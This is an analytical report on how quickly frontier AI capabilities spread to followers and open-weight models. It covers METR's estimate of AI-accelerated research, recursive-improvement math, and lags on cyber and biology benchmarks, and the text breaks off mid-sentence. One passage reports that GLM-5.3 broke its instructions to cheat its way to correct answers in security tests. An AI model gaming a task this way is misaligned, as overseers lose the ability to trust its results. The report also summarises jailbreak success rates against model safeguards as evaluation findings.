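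The researchers reviewed several families of language models, including GPT, Llama and DeepSeek, then tested some of the methods on a version of GPT-2 with about 165 million parameters. For each method, they estimated how much more compute the model would have needed to reach the same loss without it. Three compute-independent methods together cut the compute needed by a factor of about 3.5. These were layer normalisation (which keeps the numbers inside the network in a steady range), a way of encoding word order, and a faster way to calculate attention. Multi-query attention, which saves memory in large models, gave no training benefit in the small one. For compute-dependent advances, the researchers cite gains of 10 to 50 times or more, and estimate that these advances account for perhaps 99% of all past gains.

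This is evidence against a sudden discovery in a basement, but weaker evidence than the 99% figure suggests. The large gains come from published work. The team ran its own experiments at only one size, so they don't show how any method's benefit changes with scale. The experiments also measured only pre-training loss, held the data fixed and left out post-training. Nearly all the compute-dependent advances were the Transformer and its derivatives, so the conclusion rests largely on one discovery.

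That discovery doesn't fit the definition very well, because the Transformer already had a sixfold advantage in Gundlach and colleagues' runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP, which a modern AI chip can perform in seconds. XLab's result is stronger evidence about benefiting from a method than about finding one.

Muon, a more recent invention, also came from small training runs. It is a rule for adjusting a model's weights, and it came out of the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a language model of GPT-2's smallest size as fast as possible on eight chips. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) describes this origin and notes that later work found Muon also helps much larger modern models. Researchers needed large training runs only to show that it worked at that scale.

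Tom Davidson raised a related objection to the XLab study. He argued that researchers may be able to extrapolate from small experiments, and that progress in methods hasn't slowed even though fewer projects can afford runs near the frontier. Henry Josephson, who wrote the article for Epoch AI, replied that the meaning of "small" has changed. An experiment on a few hundred current chips is small for a leading company, but most independent researchers can't run one.

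Josephson also quotes a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about how large these discoveries usually are. Frontier companies often find methods that save a factor of about 1.2, sometimes 2 and once in a while 10. If the compute needed falls tenfold a year, these are worth about one month, three and a half months, and one year of ordinary progress. By the same conversion, Gundlach and colleagues' estimate of 352× for the Transformer is worth

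log₁₀(352) ≈ 2.5 years

at the scale of a large 2023 model, but less than ten months at 10¹⁵ FLOP. A discovery that replaced five years of progress in one step would have to save a factor of 100,000.

Recent jumps have been far smaller. Anthropic's best models had been gaining about 13.6 points a year on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index when the company announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that trend, which put it about five months ahead. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research, which it wouldn't describe publicly. A larger training run may also have contributed.

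If someone can explain a newly discovered method in a few pages and use it on cheap hardware, the discoverer keeps its lead over followers only while the method stays secret. Byrnes expects progress to become even more abrupt if others learn of it.

### What a description is worth to an AI agent

Zhao and colleagues used the speedrun to test how well AI agents can reproduce a known improvement. Between June 2024 and May 2025, contestants cut the training time from 45 minutes to under 3, in 21 successive records. In each of the benchmark's 19 tasks, the agent receives the program behind one of these records and has to match the speed of the next.

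Some agents received no hint about how the next record worked. Others received pseudocode (an outline of the program change), a description in ordinary prose, a short text written like a research paper, or a combination. The score for each task is

recovered = (old record − agent's time) / (old record − new record)

If a record fell from 10 minutes to 8 and the agent reached 9.2, the agent recovered 0.8 / 2 = 40% of the speed-up. Zhao and colleagues tested four models in 6,840 runs averaging about 10 hours each. Each model worked under five search procedures, and the table gives its lowest and highest average among the five.

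| Hint | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | under 20% | under 20% | under 20% | under 20% |
| Pseudocode | 40–43% | 7–20% | 13–23% | 5–18% |
| Prose | 16–26% | 6–10% | 9–19% | 3–14% |
| Short paper | 12–25% | 9–20% | 15–24% | 6–34% |
| All three | 24–46% | 24–41% | 14–26% | 10–31% |

Pseudocode at least doubled the share of the speed-up that o3-mini recovered, while prose or a short paper on its own added little. This is about as direct a measurement of the value of disclosed knowledge as exists, and it suggests that the form of a disclosure matters a great deal.

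A hint can also make an agent perform worse if the agent isn't good enough to use it. R1 generally did worse with a single hint than with none, apparently because it attempted complicated changes and broke the program. One record used a new software module that R1 and o3-mini might not have known. When the researchers gave them its documentation, both did slightly worse.

Errors also built up from task to task. In a separate test, o3-mini had all three hints but had to reproduce each record starting from its own previous attempt. It recovered about 60% of the first speed-up, about 20% of the next and none of the one after that. A follower that builds on its own imperfect copies can therefore fall behind quickly, even with good instructions for every step.

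These percentages are out of date because the agents tested used models from early 2025. The benchmark also leaves out much of what makes real replication hard. Every task starts from a working program, the model being trained is tiny, and the hints are short and relevant. But some of the tested models may have seen the winning programs in their training data, which would make the scores without hints too high and the hints more valuable than they appear.

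By 2026, AI agents were contributing to the speedrun. An April study listed in METR's *Notes* separates their contributions from those of people to see what public contests can show about the speed of AI research. Agents inside the leading companies now work on much larger problems.

### How much faster research has become

In November 2026 METR published the most detailed outside study of AI-accelerated research so far. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't be surprised if the true factor were 1.3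 or 3.

This measurement again comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, which has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Different ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration, though it thinks other factors also helped start it in late 2025.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the removals were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, note that Anthropic invited METR in while preparing to go public. METR takes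 no payment for such work, but it accepts free use of the models.

A forum writer offered another explanation of the published trend in a November 2026 comment on the 2024 thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's pace of improvement also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025. On this reading, Anthropic benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later than OpenAI did, and coding agents may have had little to do with Anthropic's speedup.

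If that is right, the doubling is an example of catching up on a known method. It would also be a one-off, so Anthropic's pace should now stay roughly constant, whereas a speed-up from AI should grow as the models improve. METR's view that other factors helped at first fits part of this explanation. The material Anthropic removed includes METR's reasons for thinking that AI is now the main cause.

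Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, finds METR's conclusion unsurprising but reports that it surprised many others. For instance, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz stresses that METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, though Anthropic also removed the analysis of bottlenecks.

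OpenAI has published estimates of how often its agents finished individual research tasks without human help (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task*, 2026).

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The success rate in October also depended heavily on the kind of work. It was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. A project made of many tasks still needs people to catch the failures. If each of five consecutive tasks succeeds 46% of the time and nobody corrects a mistake, all five succeed only about 2% of the time (0.46⁵). Researchers also choose which tasks to give the AI, and those choices may have changed between March and October.

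OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It also warned that research has many potential bottlenecks, so overall progress probably won't rise as fast as its measures of coding and experiments.

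### When research speeds itself up

Better AI can do more research, which makes AI better still. Whether this loop accelerates or fades depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Economists describe this with a returns parameter, r, which is the number of times efficiency doubles when the total amount of research done so far doubles:

efficiency = constant × (total research)^r

Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many equally capable AI researchers, so research goes twice as fast. In an invented example, the field has done 100 units of research and its AI researchers do another 100 a year. For simplicity, their pace changes only at the end of each row.

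| Total research | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 200 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 200 to 400 | 17 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| 400 to 800 | 24 months | 12 months | 3 months |
| 800 to 1,600 | 34 months | 12 months | 1.5 months |

With r = 2, doubling the total from 100 to 200 quadruples efficiency. The AI researchers now do 400 units a year, so the next 200 units take six months, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. With r = 0.5, efficiency rises only 1.4-fold while the next doubling needs twice as much research, so progress continues but slows. At r = 1, each doubling takes the same time. When r is above 1, progress accelerates without any additional people or chips, until ideas run out or something else limits it.

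Nobody can read r off the existing data with much confidence. Suppose total research effort has tripled each year. Epoch AI's range of 2× to 50× a year for falling compute needs would then imply an r between

ln(2) / ln(3) ≈ 0.6 and ln(50) / ln(3) ≈ 3.6

which lies on both sides of the critical value. Even this calculation flatters research effort, because some of the past gains came from the growing supply of compute for experiments.

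Compute could stop the acceleration because AI researchers, like human ones, have to test their ideas. A common simple assumption is that labour and experiment compute matter equally:

research speed = √(labour × experiment compute)

With the chips fixed, four times the labour makes research only twice as fast. In the example with r = 2, the second doubling then takes 12 months, like the first, instead of 6, and r must exceed 2 before progress accelerates. If extra labour can't make up for missing experiments at all, even a very high r won't make progress accelerate. Better methods reduce the compute needed for experiments of a given quality, which weakens the limit. But if XLab is right that the benefits of the most valuable methods appear only in large runs, researchers can't shrink the experiments that matter most.

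*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses the same formula to calculate how much AI must be helping Anthropic's researchers if it has doubled the pace of progress. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the parts Anthropic removed.

In the example from Anthropic's policy, doubling the pace means effective compute grows 81-fold in a year instead of 9-fold. If training compute still triples, methods must improve 81 / 3 = 27-fold instead of threefold. Since 27 is 3³, methods would be improving at three times their usual pace. With experiment compute growing as before, tripling the speed of research takes 3² = 9 times the labour. Cotra gives a range of 4 to 9 times, then raises the estimate to about 10 because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner.

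Anthropic's staff informally report a similar figure, about 12. Thomas Kwa made a more modest estimate in a July article in METR's *Notes*. Anthropic's contributors were merging 8 times as much code a day as before AI, and he inferred from this that coding agents alone had plausibly made individual researchers more than twice as productive.

Cotra's result is very sensitive to METR's estimate. Under the same assumptions, and before the correction for easy ideas, a 1.3-fold speed-up needs about 2.6 times as much labour, and a 3-fold speed-up needs 25 times as much. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. That would require an r high enough to overcome the shortage of experiment compute, and the public evidence doesn't establish that r is that high.

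### Whether leaders or followers gain more

Followers can also use AI researchers, but usually with a delay. Suppose a follower is six months behind when the leader's agents double the leader's pace. Six months later, the follower has agents as good as the leader's were, and its pace doubles too. During those six months, the leader has made twelve months of normal progress and the follower has made six, so the gap has grown from six months of normal progress to twelve. At double speed, the follower covers that gap in six months.

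The leader's margin in capability has doubled, but the follower still reaches each capability six months after the leader. Both reach it sooner than they otherwise would have. Automated research can therefore give everyone less time to prepare for a dangerous capability, even while the leader pulls further ahead.

This holds only if the follower gets as much help from its agents as the leader does, and a shortage of chips could prevent that. By the formula above, a follower with as many human researchers as the leader but a tenth of its compute does √(1 × 0.1) ≈ 32% as much research. If AI does all the work on both sides, labour also depends on chips, so the follower has a tenth of the labour too and does √(0.1 × 0.1) = 10% as much research. Leaders also have their own unreleased models, and Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's rough guess that AI companies use about 10,000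 times as much compute on their AIs as members of the public do.

However, replication should be easier to automate than discovery. The agent has a known target and can compare its result with the original, and nobody has to judge which idea is worth pursuing. The speedrun results suggest that followers' agents will benefit most from detailed disclosures such as leaked code. Anthropic's reason for withholding METR's evidence shows that the company also expects rivals to benefit from such details.

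Slight evidence suggests that the leader is extending its lead. METR found a speed-up of 1.4 when it included models from all developers, compared with 1.9 for Anthropic alone. But METR says that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others, so the difference may not reflect how much each company gains from AI.

Automated research probably favours the developers with the most chips in developing new capabilities first. A follower that only wants to match a known result needs much less automated research, and can benefit from agents a generation behind.

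## How many months open-weight models trail in dangerous capabilities

Developers who use replication, distillation or automated research still have to train a model, while someone who downloads an open-weight model only has to run it. For a group that could never train a strong model itself, the delay in getting a frontier capability is therefore almost entirely the lag between the frontier and the best open-weight model. In 2026 that lag was about four to seven months in cybersecurity. On general tests, estimates range from less than two months to ten months. In biology, the public scores aren't enough to estimate the lag in months.

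### What a download saves

The recipient still needs enough hardware to run the model. Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot announced in July 2026, is one of the largest open-weight models. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), gives its size as 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, the parameters take up 2,800 gigabytes, about the combined memory of 20 Nvidia H200 chips. Few individuals own that much hardware, but a company or a criminal group could rent it. Smaller models need much less hardware but take longer to catch up with the frontier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year.

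Running costs are modest too. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, compared them at the developers' advertised prices in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). It estimated that one long simulated cyberattack, using 100 million tokens, costs about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

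Weights are also a starting point for stronger models. The Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, published GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026, and announced GLM-5.3 two months later. GLM-5.3 more than doubled GLM-5.2's results on benchmarks of exploitation, which means turning software flaws into working attacks. Both use the same base model, and Z.ai attributes every gain to post-training in its model card for *GLM-5.3*. During those two months, anyone who had downloaded GLM-5.2 had much the same starting point as Z.ai, though not its post-training methods or data.

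The developer of a closed model, which outsiders can use only through the developer's service, can watch for misuse, ban users, improve safeguards or withdraw the model. AISI points out that a developer who publishes the weights permanently gives up these options, because people can copy the files, remove the safeguards and run the model where nobody can monitor it.

### Looking backward and looking forward

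Most published estimates of the lag count back from an open-weight model's release to the first closed model with the same score. In Epoch AI's data from May 2026, for example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index when it came out on April 20. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 on November 18, 2025, so Kimi K2.6 was five months behind it.

But Gemini 3 Pro exceeded 151.6 by almost two points, and GPT-5 had already scored 150.0 on August 7. A straight line between those two models crosses 151.6 in late September, which makes the lag nearly seven months. Scaling01 recommends either reporting the shortest and longest lags consistent with the neighbouring models, or fitting smooth trends to the open-weight and closed models and measuring the distance between them.

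Errors in the scores also make the lag uncertain. Epoch's interval for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3. GPT-5 had passed the low end more than eight months earlier, while the high end would put Kimi K2.6 level with GPT-5.5 Pro, which came out three days after it. This range somewhat overstates the uncertainty in the lag, because other models' intervals are similarly wide and skewed in the same direction, so the models probably share much of the error. Even so, an estimate of a single model's lag is rarely accurate to the month.

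A forward-looking gap is the time a follower will need to reach today's frontier. If the frontier and the follower each gain one point a month and the follower is four points behind, the gap is four months whether measured forward or backward. If the frontier then jumps five points, the backward-looking gap is still four months, because the follower matches the frontier of four months ago, but at its old pace the follower needs nine months to reach the new top score. For Kimi K3 in July 2026, scaling01 calculated a backward-looking gap of 4.4 to 5.3 months. The forward-looking gap, from the release of Claude Mythos Preview until a Chinese model matched its general score, was about 11 months on the overall trend.

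Once the follower has caught up, the forward-looking and backward-looking gaps are the same length, because both run between the same two dates. DeepSeek-R1 reached several of o1-preview's benchmark scores after 4.3 months, which was the forward-looking gap in September 2024 and the backward-looking gap in January 2025. Before a follower catches up, only the backward-looking gap can be measured. An average of the forward-looking gaps that have closed would be too short, because it would leave out those that haven't. Defenders mostly want to know the forward-looking gap, which they have to forecast.

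### General capability

Epoch AI found in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the frontier by an average of three months, or about 7 points on its index. In May 2026 it found an average of four months, or 8 points, for the period since January. The extra month may be real, but the two figures in points aren't comparable because Epoch recalculated its scores between October and May. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 were about 6 points apart in the October data and less than 3 points apart in the May data.

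A 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks gave longer lags. For each benchmark, the analysts set thresholds, usually five percentage points apart, and measured the time from when a closed model first crossed each one to when an open-weight model did. They excluded cases in which an important model was missing from the results, which left about 110. Open-weight models were 4 to 6 months behind on the nine benchmarks with public questions and 8 to 10 months behind on the eight with private questions. The gap was smallest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and had since grown on both kinds of benchmark.

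The difference between public and private tests suggests that developers of open-weight models train on public questions, or very similar ones, more than the leading developers do. Technical problems could explain part of the difference. People who run private tests often use outside hosting companies to keep their questions from the developer, and some hosts run open-weight models slightly badly. Closed models may also have had an advantage on two of the private tests, because OpenAI had access to FrontierMath and the makers of ARC-AGI had exposed some of its questions to closed models through those models' developers' services. Both problems would make the estimate of 8 to 10 months too long.

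The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's American counterpart, compared GLM-5.2 with Mythos Preview in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). It used SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, and PortBench, its own unpublished test in which a model rewrites a program in another language. GLM-5.2 scored 75% on SWE-Bench Verified, against 90% for Mythos Preview, and 42% on PortBench, against 80%. Mythos Preview's odds of success were 2.8 times those of GLM-5.2 on the public test and 5.6 times on the private one. Tuning may not explain the whole difference, because the tests also differ in difficulty and subject. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding, but on PortBench CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6. Across all its tests, CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar to GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

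*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports a much shorter lag, measured on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a scale designed for comparing models over time. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026. Claude Fable 5.1, the first publicly available closed model with an equal or higher score, had come out 64 days earlier. Other large open-weight models were further behind when they were released: Llama 3.1 405B by 71 days, Kimi K3 by 95, R1 by 130 and Amazon's Ergo by 175.

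By December 3, the lag had grown from 64 days to 93 because Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model. The lag grows by a day every day until a better one appears. If none appears for 100 days after its release, the lag will reach 164 days and will have averaged 114. The lag is therefore shortest on release day, and lags measured then will usually be shorter than averages over several months like Epoch's.

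| Measurement | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, average on its index | to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, average on its index | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Nine public benchmarks | 2026 | 4 to 6 months |
| Eight private benchmarks | 2026 | 8 to 10 months |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2 on all tests | June 2026 release | about 6 months |
| Raschka, Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 4, 2026 | 2 months |
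| Raschka, Kimi K3.1 Pro | December 3, 2026 | 3 months |

The choice of index can change the estimated lag by months. In July, scaling01 put Kimi K3 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch AI's index. By scaling01's count, tests of agents and short coding tasks make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, and Kimi K3 was strong at both. Epoch's index includes advanced mathematics, where Kimi K3 still trailed a seven-month-old OpenAI model. In September, Epoch found open-weight models about seven months behind on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

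An open-weight model can match the frontier at one task and trail it by most of a year at another, so none of these numbers is the true lag. A lag of three or four months describes ordinary commercial tasks reasonably well, but the private tests are probably a better guide for unfamiliar problems. For a dangerous capability, it is better to measure that capability directly.

### Cybersecurity

In July 2026, AISI published its first public estimate of how far open-weight models trail in hacking ability. It used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. The tasks had four levels of difficulty, from technically trained novice to expert with more than ten years' experience, and each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older.

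The second test used cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks with deliberate weaknesses. In one called The Last Ones, a model has to complete 32 steps to take over a corporate network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a leading model in this field even when new.

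From these results, AISI put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. Both ends of the newer range describe the same model, which lagged further behind on an attack with many steps than on a single skill. AISI considers the multi-step tests weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. An open-weight model may stop partway through an attack because it can't exploit a particular flaw or because it loses track of a long plan, and the step where it stops doesn't show which.

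Other groups found similar lags. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a Lyptus Research study of 291 tasks. The researchers ranked the tasks by how long a human expert would need and estimated the length of task each model could handle. Open-weight models trailed by about 5.7 months. The task length models could handle had also been doubling every 5.7 months since 2024, so an open-weight model could handle tasks about half as long as the best closed models could.

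*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) used a version of Epoch's index that covers only cybersecurity. GLM-5.3, the top-scoring open-weight model, matched a score that the best closed models had reached 6 to 7 months earlier. This lag is longer than the four months Epoch found in May for general capability, though the two estimates cover different models and dates.

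| Measurement | Best open-weight model | Cyber lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, models of January to September 2025 | several | 6 to 10 months |
| Lyptus Research, early 2026 | several | 5.7 months |
| AISI, narrow tasks, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, cyber ranges, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | almost 7 months |
| Epoch's cyber index, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

### Catching up with the first Mythos model

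Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and gave it only to selected partners because of its skill at hacking. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a later version completed one range, The Last Ones, in 6 of 10 attempts and another, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. No model had completed both ranges before. People soon argued about how long the restriction on Mythos Preview would matter.

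In CAISI's results, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored well below Mythos Preview on two hacking tests. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into attacks, GLM-5.2 captured 21% of the available points and Mythos Preview captured 57%. On a set of hacking puzzles, GLM-5.2 scored 39% and Mythos Preview scored 66%. These results contradict *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026), which said in late June, two weeks before CAISI's results, that freely available models had already closed the gap.

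Kimi K3 narrowed the gap in July but did not close it. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the strongest American models. On ExploitBench, it did not gain full control of the target program in any of the 41 tasks, while the strongest models did so in 20 on average.

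GLM-5.3 is a borderline case. Z.ai announced the model on August 14 but held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, and beat Anthropic's Fable 5. In September, Anthropic staff judged that models with the abilities that had made them restrict Mythos Preview "have now arrived". Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, was good at building complete attacks by itself. They work for a competitor of Z.ai, but outside evidence also shows the model is dangerous in practice. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had built working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that Mozilla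 had published but not yet shipped to users.

A model can have the same kind of ability as another but less of it, and Epoch's lag of 6 to 7 months doesn't settle whether GLM-5.3 was as good as Mythos Preview. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, count back from late October to late March or April, about when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Counting back the same 6 to 7 months from GLM-5.3's release in August gives January or February, before the announcement.

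The evidence for Kimi K3.1 Pro is stronger. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on December 8, compares the two models on three new ranges with stronger defences than the old ones. Mythos 5 is Anthropic's June 2026 successor to Mythos Preview, and AISI calls Kimi K3.1 Pro the first open-weight model to reach its level. Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, gives the details:

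| Range | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Doing Life, a small corporate network | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| A harder version of Doing Life | completed once | came close |
| Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range | not completed | not completed |

Ten attempts are too few to show which model is better. With 3 successes in 10, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%, and with 2 in 10, from about 3% to 56%. The match with Mythos Preview is also inferred, because AISI tested Mythos 5 here, but the inference is reasonable unless Mythos 5 is worse at hacking than its predecessor. On that basis, an open-weight model had matched Mythos Preview by November 4, when Moonshot published the weights, 6.9 months after Anthropic's announcement. If GLM-5.3 counts as a match, the delay was under five months.

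In the best-documented forecast from mid-2026, Scaling01 predicted that this would take longer. Scaling01 converted Mythos Preview's score on Anthropic's version of Epoch's general index to an estimated 161 on Epoch's own. Based on the trend for the best Chinese models, they would reach 161 on March 7, 2027, with a 90% range from late December 2026 to mid-June 2027. Separate trends for the two fastest-improving Chinese companies gave December 23, 2026 for Moonshot and December 31 for Z.ai. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro seven weeks before its forecast date and three days before the start of that forecast's 90% range.

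AISI's result doesn't prove scaling01 wrong, because it is about hacking and the forecast was about general capability. But general capability may also have arrived early. Scaling01 gives Fable 5 a score of 160, almost the same as Mythos Preview's, and Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Fable 5 on the index that Raschka used. However, Kimi K3 was much closer to the frontier on Artificial Analysis's other index than on Epoch's, so K3.1 Pro might not beat Fable 5 on Epoch's index.

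Simply adding AISI's lag of 4 to 7 months to April 7 would have done better. That gives a window from August 7 to November 7, and both GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro fall within it. AISI had warned that its July result didn't predict whether open-weight models would repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in the spring. They repeated it after about the usual delay, and AISI concluded in December that the gap had broadly held.

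Martin reports that two frontier models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, have since completed Zero Energy. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, so the gap on Zero Energy had been open for more than three months when AISI published its December results.

### Biology

The evidence is much thinner for biology. CAISI's July assessment includes two science tests that cover biology together with chemistry and physics:

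| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 91.4% | 90.4% | 92.9% | 90.9% | 95.5% |
| FrontierScience | 74.5% | 73.5% | 83.0% | 79.5% | 79.0% |

The standard errors are between 1.5 and 3.1 points, so most of the differences on GPQA could be due to chance. The best models are also close to the maximum score, which hides any lead they have. On FrontierScience, the 8.5-point gap between GLM-5.2 and Mythos Preview is about twice its standard error, so it is probably real.

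Neither test measures whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Answering biology exam questions is a different skill from guiding a novice through laboratory work, so a model could be good at only one. The scores show that open-weight models have much of the scientific knowledge that closed models have, but the scores can't be converted into a lag in months for a dangerous capability. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models it tested, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI scored those answers for detail, not accuracy.

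### What makes a lag look too short or too long

Developers use their best models privately before they announce them. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, six weeks before its announcement. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched it 8.3 months after that date and 6.9 months after the announcement. The earlier date is better for measuring how quickly followers catch up, but the announcement is better for measuring how much time defenders had, because Anthropic's partners could start using the model to find and fix flaws only when they got access. Some comparisons also exclude restricted models altogether. Raschka counts only publicly available models and warns that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

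The private tests suggest that tuning to benchmarks makes open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are. In cybersecurity, tuning is hard to separate from real improvement. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 on cyber tasks in controlled environments, which probably helps with both CyberGym and real attacks. Some high scores are less meaningful. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers tests by the security company Irregular in which the model succeeded at multi-stage attacks but also broke its instructions to get correct answers. Such cheating inflates a score if the shortcut exists only in the test, although a real attacker wouldn't mind a model that breaks rules.

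Safeguards can lower a closed model's score without making the model less capable. If a closed model refuses half the tasks in a hacking test, an evaluator who counts refusals as failures may wrongly conclude that an open-weight rival has caught up. AISI and CAISI avoided most of this problem in their tests of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 by using versions of the American models with the outer layer of safeguards switched off. Developers may not do this in their own comparisons. Refusals by Fable 5 could have contributed to its scoring lower than GLM-5.3 on CyberGym.

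For some purposes, however, the lower score is the relevant one, because a criminal can use only the abilities that a closed model's safeguards let through. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks in AISI's December tests, and each successful attack cost about $42. An open-weight model that is months behind in ability can therefore be the most useful hacking tool available to a criminal. Safeguards may also slow the developers that are behind. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Kimi K3 was weak at exploitation because Anthropic's filters had kept answers about exploitation out of any data distilled from Claude.

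Other errors make open-weight models look worse than they are. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of them, though a determined user would. Performance depends heavily on the computing budget, and also on the wording of the instructions. Lyptus Research found that raising GPT-5.3-Codex's limit from two million to ten million tokens let it handle tasks that take an expert 10.5 hours, up from 3.1 hours. CAISI's mathematics scores for GLM-5.2 were 5 to 10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai had recommended.

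A developer can also remove a skill before it publishes the weights, for example by leaving material about cyberattacks out of the training data. The published model is then less capable than what the developer can build, so a lag based on it overstates how long that developer takes to catch up. The model may also understate what others can do with the weights, since someone with suitable data could train some of the missing skill back in.

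## Turning rates and delays into dates with error ranges

Forecasters can estimate a follower's arrival date in two ways. They can calculate when the compute needed will fall to an amount the follower can afford, or they can add the lag of earlier followers to the date of the first arrival. The first method often gives a delay of years and the second a delay of months, because they usually describe different followers.

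### The compute method

Suppose the first model with some capability took C operations to train, and a follower can afford B. If the compute needed falls by a factor g each year (the catch-up rate), it is C / gᵗ after t years. If the follower's budget grows by a factor h each year, it is B × hᵗ by then. The two are equal when

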